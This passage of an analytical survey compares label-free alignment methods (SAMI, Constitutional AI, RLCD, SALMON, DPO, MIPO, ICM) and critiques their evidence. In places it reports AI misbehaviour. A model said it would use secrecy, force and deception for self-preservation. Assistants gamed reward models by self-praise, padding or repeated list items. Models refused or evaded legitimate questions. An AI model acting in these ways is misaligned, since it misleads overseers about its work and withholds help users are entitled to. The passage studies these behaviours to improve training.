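The held-out results are the best evidence that SAMI teaches something more general than a few phrases. If the model had only memorised how to respond to particular principles, it should have done worse on new ones, and it did not. However, some of the new principles resemble the old ones. Training on humorous and skeptical summaries is some preparation for satire and sarcasm, and "analytical" is close to "scientific". All twenty principles also concern summaries of Reddit posts, so the experiment does not test transfer to another task.

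The benefit of reasoning first is uncertain. After three rounds, the gain was 8.6 points on the trained principles and 3.6 on the held-out ones. If the standard error of each difference is about 4 points, only the larger gain is near the threshold for significance. It is also unclear whether the base model reasoned first in these comparisons. If it did not, the higher win rates are partly due to reasoning.

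After SAMI training, Llama 3 70B won 60% to 69% of comparisons with its base version, while Mistral 7B won about 70% on summaries. These win rates can't show which model gained more, because a stronger base model is harder to beat and the two experiments used different principles. They therefore don't establish Fränken and colleagues' conclusion that SAMI "benefits from stronger models". Llama 3 70B also wasn't compared with an instruction-tuned model, and Fränken and colleagues suggest testing it against Llama 3 70B Instruct in future work.

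### What the trained models write

The published examples show the responses GPT-4 was choosing between, and in some of them the trained model clearly follows the constitution better. One constitution asked for a minimalist summary in plain text. Given that constitution, the untrained Llama 3 70B summarised a post about dating after a long relationship in 32 words, while the trained version used 12: "Person feels confused after long-term relationship. Wants advice on how to flirt/date."

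The example in pirate language also improved with training, though less obviously. The untrained model already wrote fluent pirate, but it consoled the poster and told him there were plenty of fish in the sea instead of summarising his post. The trained model kept the pirate voice and covered most of the story, including the ex who had quickly found someone new.

On another post, the untrained Mistral 7B repeated one sentence about a girlfriend's jealousy until it reached the length limit, while the trained version wrote a normal summary. GPT-4 would surely prefer the normal summary, but avoiding such repetition is basic fluency and has little to do with principles. If such failures were common, they would account for part of the high win rates against base models.

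The reply about picking locks is harder to judge. The untrained model gave instructions, while the trained one said that picking locks is "illegal in most jurisdictions" and recommended a licensed locksmith. This follows the constitution's pattern for harmful requests, which is to decline and offer an alternative. But people have ordinary reasons to ask, and opening one's own lock is legal in many places, so the trained model's reply is more cautious but less accurate on this point.

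When a user asked for the actor Ryan Reynolds's email address, both versions of the model declined and suggested other ways to contact him. The untrained model's reply was 43 words long, and the trained model's was 118. The extra text includes the remark about "the scope of my constitution", a suggestion to try fan clubs, and a reminder to respect privacy. Very little of it helps the user, but the objective rewards it because it makes the reply more recognisable as the product of a constitution that asks for detail and lawful alternatives. GPT-4 may have rewarded it too, since it was told to look for alignment with that constitution.

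Similar signals appear in replies to innocent questions. When asked about wild dogs, the trained model thanked the user for the question and warned against keeping wild dogs as pets, which the user had not asked about. Both versions of the model treated "wild dogs" as another name for dingoes and left out African wild dogs, so the six gradient steps changed the manner of the reply but did not correct the mistake. In the reply about pranks with a pen, the last of the trained model's five suggestions repeats the first word for word, which makes the list look more detailed than a list of four.

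One constitution asked for informal language and as many emojis as possible to convey the main ideas. The trained Llama 3 70B produced a shortened version of the post in the poster's own voice, with emojis scattered through it. The emojis make it easy to tell which constitution was in the prompt, but they are mostly decorative, and the summary would mean the same without them. In one text version of the paper by Fränken and colleagues, the word "wig" follows many of the summary's sentences. This is probably an emoji that software misread when converting the file, not gibberish from the model.

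Fränken and colleagues call these examples representative, but there are only about a dozen, too few to show how often a trained model follows a principle in substance and how often it only claims to. A judge that was not given the constitution could help distinguish the two cases.

### Later tests

Govande used such a judge in the one follow-up study that tests the method closely, and found no gain in overall quality. More worrying for SAMI, when Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, generated its own training data, the responses did not provide enough signal to learn from. The tasks included coding, mathematics, reasoning and role-play. Govande therefore generated the training data with the tuned version, which brings in what that model learned from demonstrations and preference data.

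Here the central claim failed on a newer model than Mistral 7B, but it is hard to know how much weight to give this result. Govande does not report how poor the base model's responses were or how many attempts were made. The tasks were also much more varied than dialogue and summaries. A base model that can't reliably write working code may write equally bad code under either constitution, which would leave little for SAMI to contrast.

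The study includes a version of the missing control, comparing the SAMI model with the fine-tuned baseline it started as a copy of. The SAMI model's 58% win rate suggests that the contrast adds something beyond imitation. The gains were largest in mathematics and role-play, and smallest in coding and in science and engineering questions. Govande describes the results as preliminary.

In the second experiment, on school mathematics, Mistral 7B generated its own data, which was then heavily filtered. The step-by-step solution had to be at least three times as long as the concise one, the two had to begin differently, and neither could end in a loop. These filters need no preference labels, but they select pairs that already contrast strongly. With ten attempts per problem, SAMI raised accuracy by 3.9%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the step-by-step solutions raised it by 10.1%.

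No one appears to have published a replication of the three original experiments, or a test of SAMI in its original form on a base model released in 2025 or 2026. Seneque and colleagues used a model that was already instruction-tuned, so their work does not fill this gap. The evidence that a base model can learn to follow constitutions from its own responses therefore comes mainly from experiments on Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, with GPT-4 as the only judge. Newer base models may well start with a stronger link between principles and behaviour, partly because recent web text contains many conversations with AI assistants. That could make SAMI work better or leave less for it to add.

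## Comparison with training on preferences

SAMI gets its training signal from how a constitution changes the model's own responses. Most other methods that start from written principles use them to rank responses, then train on those rankings much as RLHF does. In some, a model with a principle in its prompt picks the better response. In others, the prompt that produced each response determines its rank.

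### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without having people label harmful responses. They started with a model they had trained with RLHF on human rankings for helpfulness only. Such a model tends to help with harmful requests too.

In the first stage, this helpful model responds to prompts that people or a model wrote to provoke harmful responses. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. One instruction then tells the model to critique what is harmful in its response, and a second tells it to rewrite the response. The rewritten response advises against the hacking as an invasion of privacy. Each principle is a pair of such instructions. Bai and colleagues wrote sixteen principles and drew one at random for each of four rounds of revision.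 They then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions for 182,831 prompts, along with the helpful model's responses to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, usually a base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, receives both responses and one of sixteen principles for choosing between them. Its probabilities for the two options become the label, so a close call might count as 0.55 to 0.45. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues added 135,296 human-labelled helpfulness comparisons, trained a reward model on the mixture, and finished with reinforcement learning. Human rankings therefore supplied over 40% of the reward model's comparisons and had also shaped the helpful model that wrote the revisions.

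The number of principles had little effect on the revisions' harmlessness scores, which came from a reward model trained on human rankings. Bai and colleagues kept all sixteen because using more principles made the responses more varied, which helps reinforcement learning.

### A single principle

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) reduced the constitution to roughly one instruction, to do what is best for humanity. They looked at problems that ordinary harmlessness labels may miss. For example, when they asked a model trained on helpfulness rankings what it would do to keep something essential to its survival, it listed secrecy, force and deception.

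For comparison, they wrote four principles against each of five specific traits, including a stated desire for power or self-preservation. A base model with these principles in its prompt chose the better response in each pair, and they trained a reward model on its choices. They trained a second reward model the same way, using the general principle. At 175 billion parameters, the second reward model was only slightly worse at rejecting statements that showed the traits. It was also better at identifying ordinary harmful responses than a reward model trained on human rankings for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Smaller models did much worse on many of the traits.

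Kundu and colleagues then used the general reward model for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting model almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with the longer constitution, and it expressed less desire for power. But the longer constitution gave finer control over specific harms.

A base model can evidently do a lot with a very short description of good conduct, which fits the idea that pretraining supplies most of the content. It also means that the people who write the principle decide very little. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the model fills in "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour the perspectives that appear there most often, and that this is hard to detect before release. The experiment also still used human helpfulness rankings to train the model from which reinforcement learning started, and more of them to train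 the reward model.

### RLCD and contrasting prompts

When a model ranks two of its own responses, they often differ little in quality. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants to spread an insulting claim about someone. LLaMA 7B wrote two responses that both went along with the plan, then gave the second a 58% chance of being better. About 60% of its labels had probabilities even closer to 50%.

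RLCD produces a clearer difference by generating the two responses from different prompts, one describing the assistant's reply as harmless and the other as harmful. In the same example, the first response called the claim a bad idea and the second told the user to go ahead. RLCD automatically labels the first as better. These pairs train a reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning on the base model.

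RLCD's opposing descriptions are similar to SAMI's constitution and its opposite, but RLCD specifies which description is good. RLCD also trains the model on the original query without the description, so the model learns to behave well without being told to. SAMI leaves the constitution in the prompt and trains the model to follow whichever version it is given.

Yang and colleagues recommend that the two prompts differ in as few words as possible, so that the responses differ only in the intended quality. ENIGMA's Sufficiency Index supports the opposite approach, since it rose when the negative principles shared fewer words with the positive ones. Very different prompts make responses easy to tell apart, but the difference may have nothing to do with the principle.

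The main experiments started from the base model LLaMA 7B and compared RLCD with two alternatives. One was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the general name for the second stage of Constitutional AI, in which a model ranks pairs of responses to the same prompt. The other was context distillation on the good responses alone. GPT-4 preferred RLCD to RLAIF in 84.8% of comparisons on harmlessness and 85.4% on helpfulness. When the larger LLaMA 30B generated and ranked the training responses, these figures fell to 60.3% and 47.8%.

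On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred RLCD to context distillation in 69.7% of comparisons, but people who compared 200 pairs gave the two methods nearly equal average scores, 4.51 and 4.49 on a scale from 1 to 8. The bad responses and the reward model may therefore have added little to harmlessness beyond what imitating the good responses achieved.

Yang and colleagues also tested how well the reward models matched 2,000 human rankings:

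| Reward model | Harmlessness, % agreement | Helpfulness, % agreement |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, data from LLaMA 7B | 35.6 | 60.6 |
| RLCD, data from LLaMA 7B | 52.4 | 64.4 |
| RLAIF, data from LLaMA 30B | 45.7 | 66.2 |
| RLCD, data from LLaMA 30B | 55.9 | 66.7 |

On harmlessness, RLCD agreed with human labels only slightly more often than chance, and RLAIF agreed less often than chance. Yang and colleagues note that the human labels may contain errors or biases.

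Another test kept RLCD's response pairs but had a model decide which response was better, instead of automatically preferring the one written to be good. With LLaMA 7B, training on the automatic labels worked far better, and the resulting model won 86.0% of comparisons on harmlessness. With LLaMA 30B, the two kinds of label worked about equally well. This suggests that a small model can write a good and a bad response on request even when it can't reliably tell them apart.

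The automatic label can be wrong. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that a model may misunderstand the prompt or happen to write a poor response to the good prompt. Its method therefore uses the contrasting prompts again to score both responses, then trains with a form of DPO.

### SALMON and a reward model that takes principles as input

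An ordinary reward model has one fixed standard, and changing it requires new labels and new training. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built a reward model that takes a list of principles as input, along with the query and the response.

To train it, the model being aligned compares two of its own responses under each principle in turn. Each training example combines the pair with a random selection of principles, some replaced by their opposites. The principle on which the two responses' scores differ most decides the label. For instance, if response A is slightly more concise and response B is much more ethical, B wins. If the example contains the opposite of the ethical principle, A wins. As in SAMI, the opposites make the model's judgments depend on the content of the principles.

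During reinforcement learning, the reward model receives three principles for each query. In early runs, the assistant earned reward without giving better answers by offering general advice instead of a solution, praising its own response, or adding unrequested lessons. Sun and colleagues wrote a principle against each habit and added it to the reward model's input, and they report that this worked very well. With an ordinary reward model, developers usually correct such habits by collecting new human rankings.

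"SALMON: Self-Alignment with Instructable Reward Models" describes an assistant, Dromedary-2, built from the base model Llama 2 70B. The model was first fine-tuned with a version of SELF-ALIGN that used six examples, then trained with SALMON. Dromedary-2 scored 7.37 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.88 for Llama 2 Chat. The paper lists no preference annotations for Dromedary-2 and more than 1.4 million for Llama 2 Chat. However, the count for Dromedary-2 includes only new annotations, and the paper also reports using 160,000 existing human rankings from HH-RLHF early in the reward model's training.

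The improvement from SALMON itself was modest, since Dromedary-2 already scored 6.91 before reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues later measured 7.20 for the tuned Llama 2 70B on the same benchmark, which would narrow Dromedary-2's lead to 0.17.

### What DPO and SAMI leave undetermined

DPO removes the separate reward model, as SAMI does, and the two methods have similar formulas. RLHF tries to increase a reward $r$ while keeping the model close to its original version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This problem has a known best solution:

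$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to express the reward in terms of the trained model, $\pi_\theta$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is DPO's implicit reward, written $\hat{r}(x,y)$ below, which is positive if training has made the response more likely. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to one query and cancels when two of them are compared. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

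$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_w) - \hat{r}(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. SAMI's counterpart to the implicit reward, from the contrast over constitutions, is

$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi(y \mid x, c_k)}$$

Both quantities compare the probability of a response with a baseline. DPO's baseline is the original model given the same query, while SAMI's is the current model averaged over the sampled constitutions. DPO also requires a label for which response is better, whereas SAMI requires only a record of which constitution produced the response.

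DPO determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the query. The reward can rank two answers to a question about pie, but it can't rank either against an answer to a question about locks. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this term doesn't affect which model is best.

The loss for a single pair also doesn't determine the probabilities of the two responses. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and both responses start with a log-probability of −50. If training moves the preferred response to −45 and the other to −65, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −1.5. If it moves them to −60 and −80, the rewards are −1 and −3. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the loss is the same, even though the preferred response becomes about 22,000 times less likely in the second case.

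SAMI's contrast over constitutions doesn't depend on how likely a response is overall, so it can't capture anything that makes a response better or worse regardless of the constitution, such as factual accuracy in a summary. A human ranking can include such qualities. SAMI's contrast over responses compares different responses, but its labels come from the same constitutions and add no independent judgement of quality.

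### MIPO

*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) connects the two approaches. Its method, Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO), makes preference pairs without judging any responses and trains on them with DPO. In each pair, a response generated from the correct prompt is preferred over one generated from a random, unrelated prompt.

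To see what this teaches, imagine a classifier that receives a prompt and two responses and has to say which response belongs to the prompt. The best score it can give each response is the pointwise mutual information between prompt and response,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the average probability of the response over all prompts. A response scores highly if it is much more likely after this prompt than after others, so a stock phrase that could follow any prompt scores about zero. DPO is a classifier of this kind, with its implicit reward as the score. Training on these pairs therefore pushes the implicit reward towards the pointwise mutual information, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the equation for the best model gives

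$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the formula OPAD uses to amplify a principle during decoding. OPAD applies it one token at a time without changing the weights, while MIPO trains the weights to produce the effect over whole responses.

A second version of MIPO is better suited to principles. It keeps the query the same and changes only a description of the user. For example, a request to explain random variables might come with a note that the user has a doctorate in mathematics or is in seventh grade. The rejected response comes from a prompt with the wrong description or none at all.

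MIPO's target depends only on the original model, which stays fixed, whereas SAMI's estimate depends on the model being trained. Nam and colleagues expected a fixed target to be harder to exploit. To test this, they used reinforcement learning to maximise mutual information as estimated by the model being trained. On one dataset, this lowered the win rate of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 63.5% to 39.7%.

They tested personalisation on five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The baseline was the same model with the user's description in its prompt. A larger model judged each response against a reference, which was either the response a real user had chosen or one written by GPT-4o. Nam and colleagues also trained the same models with SAMI's loss and with RLAIF, using a frozen copy of each model as its own judge. The win rates in per cent, averaged over the three datasets, were:

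| Instruction-tuned model | Prompt only | RLAIF | SAMI | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.6 | 73.6 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.4 | 86.9 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.3 | 34.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.9 | 65.5 | 70.6 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0 | 73.4 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

Nam and colleagues report relative gains of 3% to 16% for MIPO, and 51% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. In percentage points, the gains range from about 2 to 24. The published figures also come from whichever way of choosing rejected responses scored best, so they slightly overstate the method's performance.

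SAMI did nearly as well as MIPO on most of the models, which is independent evidence that SAMI's loss works, although none of these are base models. RLAIF was weakest on the smallest models but beat both SAMI and MIPO on the largest. Yang and colleagues saw a similar change between LLaMA 7B and 30B. Methods that contrast prompts seem to help most when a model is a poor judge, so their advantage over model-made rankings may well disappear in current frontier models.

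On Llama 3.3 70B, MIPO won 54% to 62% of comparisons with the prompted model, depending on the judge. The dataset has 84 test queries. If the comparison used only those, the standard error is about 5 points, and the 54% result could be due to chance.

The first version of MIPO, with random prompts, also improved results on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.2 1B's average accuracy rose from 37.7% to 45.3%, a relative gain of 20%, and the other four models gained between 0.5 and 2.6 points. These gains are surprising because the rejected responses answer different questions, rather than being wrong solutions to the same one. A possible explanation is that the formula makes the model favour responses it was already likely to give to the particular question, which helps if those responses tend to be right. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same preferred responses lowered the average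 for all five models, so the contrast with rejected responses matters.

MIPO's pairs are synthetic preferences, since each pair marks one response as better than the other. Two of the three personalisation datasets also draw on human preferences. Their users had chosen between responses without stating what they wanted, so Nam and colleagues had GPT-4o infer a description of each user from those choices, and used the descriptions in both training and testing.

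### The methods side by side

| Method | Starting model | Human preference labels | Model-made labels | Demonstrations | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Usually an instruction-tuned model | Yes | No | Usually | Yes |
| DPO | Usually an instruction-tuned model | Yes | No | Usually | No |
| Constitutional AI | Base model, fine-tuned on a helpful RLHF model's responses | 135,296, on helpfulness | 182,831, on harmlessness | A few, in prompts | Yes |
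| Kundu and colleagues | Model trained with RLHF for helpfulness | Yes, on helpfulness | Yes, from one general principle | A few, in prompts | Yes |
| RLCD | Base model | None | None; the prompt fixes the label | None | Yes |
| SALMON | Base model after SELF-ALIGN | 160,000, from an existing dataset | Yes, one per principle | Six, in a prompt | Yes, with principles as input |
| SAMI | Base model | None | None | None | No |
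| MIPO | Instruction-tuned model | None directly; some user descriptions come from human choices | None; the prompt fixes the label | None beyond earlier tuning | No |

Only RLCD and SAMI start from an untuned base model and use no human labels, model judgements or demonstrations. RLCD is arguably a little stricter, because people wrote its contrasting phrases, whereas an instruction-tuned model wrote SAMI's principles. But RLCD trains on pairs marked better and worse, while SAMI treats each response as correct for the constitution used to generate it.

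### What rankings add to principles

Written principles usually don't specify how much each one matters. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take a painkiller after drinking. A principle about brevity favours a one-line answer, and a principle about avoiding harm favours a warning. Neither specifies how long the warning can be before it becomes tiresome. People who rank many such answers show roughly how long a warning they would accept, even if they couldn't put the limit into words. Their rankings can also reflect tone, as with the annotators who disliked the shorter reply to the message about a "flurk".

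Such conflicts are easy to find even in documents that developers wrote carefully. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined model specifications, in which developers set out how their models should behave. The researchers gave twelve frontier models over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent in scenarios where the models strongly disagreed. The researchers also found contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and too little detail to separate better responses from worse ones. Because they designed every scenario to force a choice, the results don't show how often such conflicts come up in ordinary use.

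Each method needs a way to settle conflicts between principles. Constitutional AI draws one principle at random for each comparison, so a concern that appears in ten of the sixteen principles carries more weight than one that appears in two. SALMON uses the principle on which the two responses' scores differ most. SAMI has no rule, so the balance depends on how the base model responds when both principles are in its prompt. None of these is obviously what the people writing a constitution would choose. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that balancing conflicting principles can give unexpected results.

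### What rankings hide

Rankings also contain the annotators' mistakes and habits, and these are hard to see in the data. An earlier Anthropic assistant, trained on human rankings, often refused to discuss controversial subjects. After one objectionable query, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues traced this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasion when asked to choose the more harmless response. No written rule favoured evasion, so there was none to correct. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can realistically summarise what a model learns from tens of thousands of labels.

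A bad principle is easier to find and change than a flaw in preference labels. Constitutional AI models that were trained for too long became preachy and added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve. But a model can interpret a seemingly clear principle in an unexpected way, and its interpretation is no easier to inspect than a crowdworker's reasons. A constitution therefore makes the developer's intention public but doesn't guarantee that the training data matches it.

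Rankings can also help developers choose principles, which takes far fewer rankings than training a reward model. Kyrychenko and colleagues used only 300 conversations from HH-RLHF to shorten Anthropic's constitution. A developer could have people rank a small sample of responses, look for cases where the principles favour a response that people ranked lower, and revise the wording. This would use some preference data, but it would catch some errors that a method like SAMI cannot detect on its own.

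### The closest comparison with RLHF

A fair test would train the same base model twice, once on principles and once on human rankings, using the same queries and judges who apply the same standard. SAMI narrowly beat Mistral 7B Instruct on dialogue, but the two models had completely different training. In their main experiments, Yang et al. and Nam et al. compare their methods with feedback generated by models instead of human rankings. Dromedary-2 and Llama 2 Chat share a base model but differ in most other respects.

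In the original Constitutional AI study, Bai and colleagues trained some 52-billion-parameter models with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Others, the constitutional models, were trained with human labels for helpfulness and model-made labels for harmlessness. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts. Crowdworkers then talked to 24 versions of the models and compared their responses, 10,274 times for helpfulness and 8,135 times for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were more harmless than those trained entirely on human labels.

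There were two important differences besides the labels. Reinforcement learning for the constitutional models began after fine-tuning on the revised responses, while the RLHF models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The standard for harmlessness had also changed. The workers who labeled the training data had simply chosen the more harmless response, but those who judged the final models had instructions to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Bai and colleagues think this change probably lowered the RLHF models' scores.

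The result is good evidence that a model given principles can replace human labellers for harmlessness. It is much weaker evidence that principles work better than rankings, since new human labels collected under the revised instructions might have worked as well. It also doesn't show how an assistant trained without any human rankings would compare, because the constitutional models were trained to be helpful on the same human labels as the RLHF models.

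## Eliciting moral judgements from base models without labels

In Constitutional AI, a base model can judge which of two responses better fits a principle, usually with worked examples in its prompt. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B directly which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, and it did no better than guessing. They introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which has a base model label a collection of such questions so that the labels fit together, then trains the model on those labels. Like SAMI, ICM needs no external ranking, but it elicits a model's judgements instead of its responses.

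### Contrast-Consistent Search

Research on eliciting knowledge without labels began with Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), answers each question both "yes" and "no" and records the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads each version. A small classifier turns these into two probabilities, $p^+$ that "yes" is true and $p^-$ that "no" is true. Training reduces

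$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when one of them is 0, which stops the classifier from giving 0.5 to everything.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a classifier trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. The formula doesn't determine which answers are the true ones, since a classifier with true and false swapped satisfies it equally well. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading scored higher. Many other features come in opposites, such as whether a review is positive or negative, and CCS may find one of those instead of truth.

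### How ICM scores a set of labels

ICM starts with a set of claims, $x_1$ to $x_N$, and tries to label each one true or false. Its score for a labelled set $D$ has two parts. The first, mutual predictability, is how well the base model can predict each label when its prompt contains all the other claims with their labels:

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims})$$

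This is high when the labels all seem to express one idea that the model recognises. Logical consistency is the other part. A simple rule marks certain pairs of labels as contradictory. For example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. Writing $\mathcal{I}(D)$ for the count of contradictions, the full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues usually start with $\alpha = 50$.

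They illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The table adds invented probabilities to show how the score works. The published formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so two contradictory pairs give $\mathcal{I} = 4$.

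| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | $\mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ with α = 1 | $U$ with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 | −138.6 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |

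The first three rows contain no contradictions, so only mutual predictability separates them. The labels in the third row mix two standards, approving of both honesty and cheating, and are hard to predict from one another. The second row is as orderly as the first, but every label is reversed. It scores lower only because the model learned the meaning of "harmless" in pretraining, and lying does not fit that meaning. CCS has no comparable way to tell true from false.

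In the last row, every claim is labelled true, which makes the labels very easy to predict. With $\alpha = 1$ the contradictions rule this labelling out, but with $\alpha = 50$ it gets the best score in the table. Wen and colleagues had the same problem in practice. Maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

### The search

A thousand claims have $2^{1000}$ possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM therefore starts with about eight randomly labelled examples and adds labels one at a time.

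At each step the software picks an example, favouring unlabelled ones that are logically related to examples it has already labelled. Given the other labelled examples, the base model assigns the new one its most probable label. If this contradicts an earlier label, the software tries every consistent way of labelling the two and keeps the one with the highest score, which may change the earlier label. The software may also return to an example it has already labelled and change the label.

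It then compares the score before and after the step. If the score rose, it keeps the change. If the score fell, it keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in score. The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, a technique borrowed from simulated annealing.

This tolerance matters because each label adds a log probability to the score, and a log probability is never positive. The score can rise only if the new label makes earlier ones easier to predict or removes a contradiction. With $\alpha = 50$, a label with probability 0.9 and no effect on the others lowers the score by about 5.3. The search would accept it 59% of the time at the first step, but less than 2% of the time at the thousandth, when $T$ is about 1.3.

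Wen and colleagues needed two to four steps per example on average. When they started from labels that were all wrong, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark fell only moderately. After the search, the labelled examples can go into a prompt or serve as training data.

### Results on three benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three kinds of judgement. GSM8K verification asks whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. TruthfulQA asks whether an answer avoids a common misconception. Alpaca asks which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. They used Llama 3.1 8B for mathematics and the 70B version for the others. Accuracy in per cent, with fine-tuning in every column except CCS, was:

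| Task | ICM labels | Dataset's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

On the first two tasks, ICM came within about a point of training on correct answers. On Alpaca, it did better than training on human choices. Alpaca's training set had one person's choice for each pair, while the test used the majority view of four people. ICM's labels seem to be less noisy than a single annotator's, but the test still measured agreement with human preferences.

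In another test, models learned less from labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had their errors placed at random. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes would also be ones the model was already inclined to make, and training on them would reinforce that inclination.

### An assistant trained on unsupervised judgements

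The ordinary version of ICM puts its labelled examples in the model's prompt, which has room for about 160 Alpaca examples. Examples from real assistant training can each be thousands of tokens long, so for these Wen and colleagues used fine-tuning instead. They divided the examples into groups, trained a copy of the model on all but one group, and had that copy relabel the group left out.

They used this version with the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. On average the two assistants scored about the same, though the unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and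 worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, which presumably learned from human preferences itself, and no people compared the assistants.

The unsupervised reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, it had been slightly more accurate. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the work, reports that an assistant built from Haiku also beat its human-supervised counterpart. Wen and colleagues expect ICM's advantage to return once models judge better than people do, but results from these two models can't show that.

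"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" proposes combining Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) with a constitution. For each principle, ICM would label which response follows it better, and a reward model would learn from those labels. People would still have to write the principles and check that the model understood them as intended.

### How much of this is due to ICM

Much simpler methods do nearly as well. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of correct labels. Another method removed contradictions from the model's own predictions, used them as examples for a further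 round, and closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Base models apparently do badly without examples mainly because the prompt doesn't make the task clear, and almost any examples make it clearer.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. As with SAMI, someone without correct labels could not tell when to stop. Wen and colleagues report that a member of their team replicated the findings with different code, so the result may depend on implementation details.

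The TruthfulQA result has a more basic problem, which is that its consistency rule leaks information from the answer key. The rule requires answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their true labels match. For example, four wrong answers to a question about European cities must all be labelled true or all be labelled false, so a model that recognises one as wrong can label the other three correctly. Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule lowered accuracy only moderately, so the leak probably explains part of the 90.9% but not most of it.

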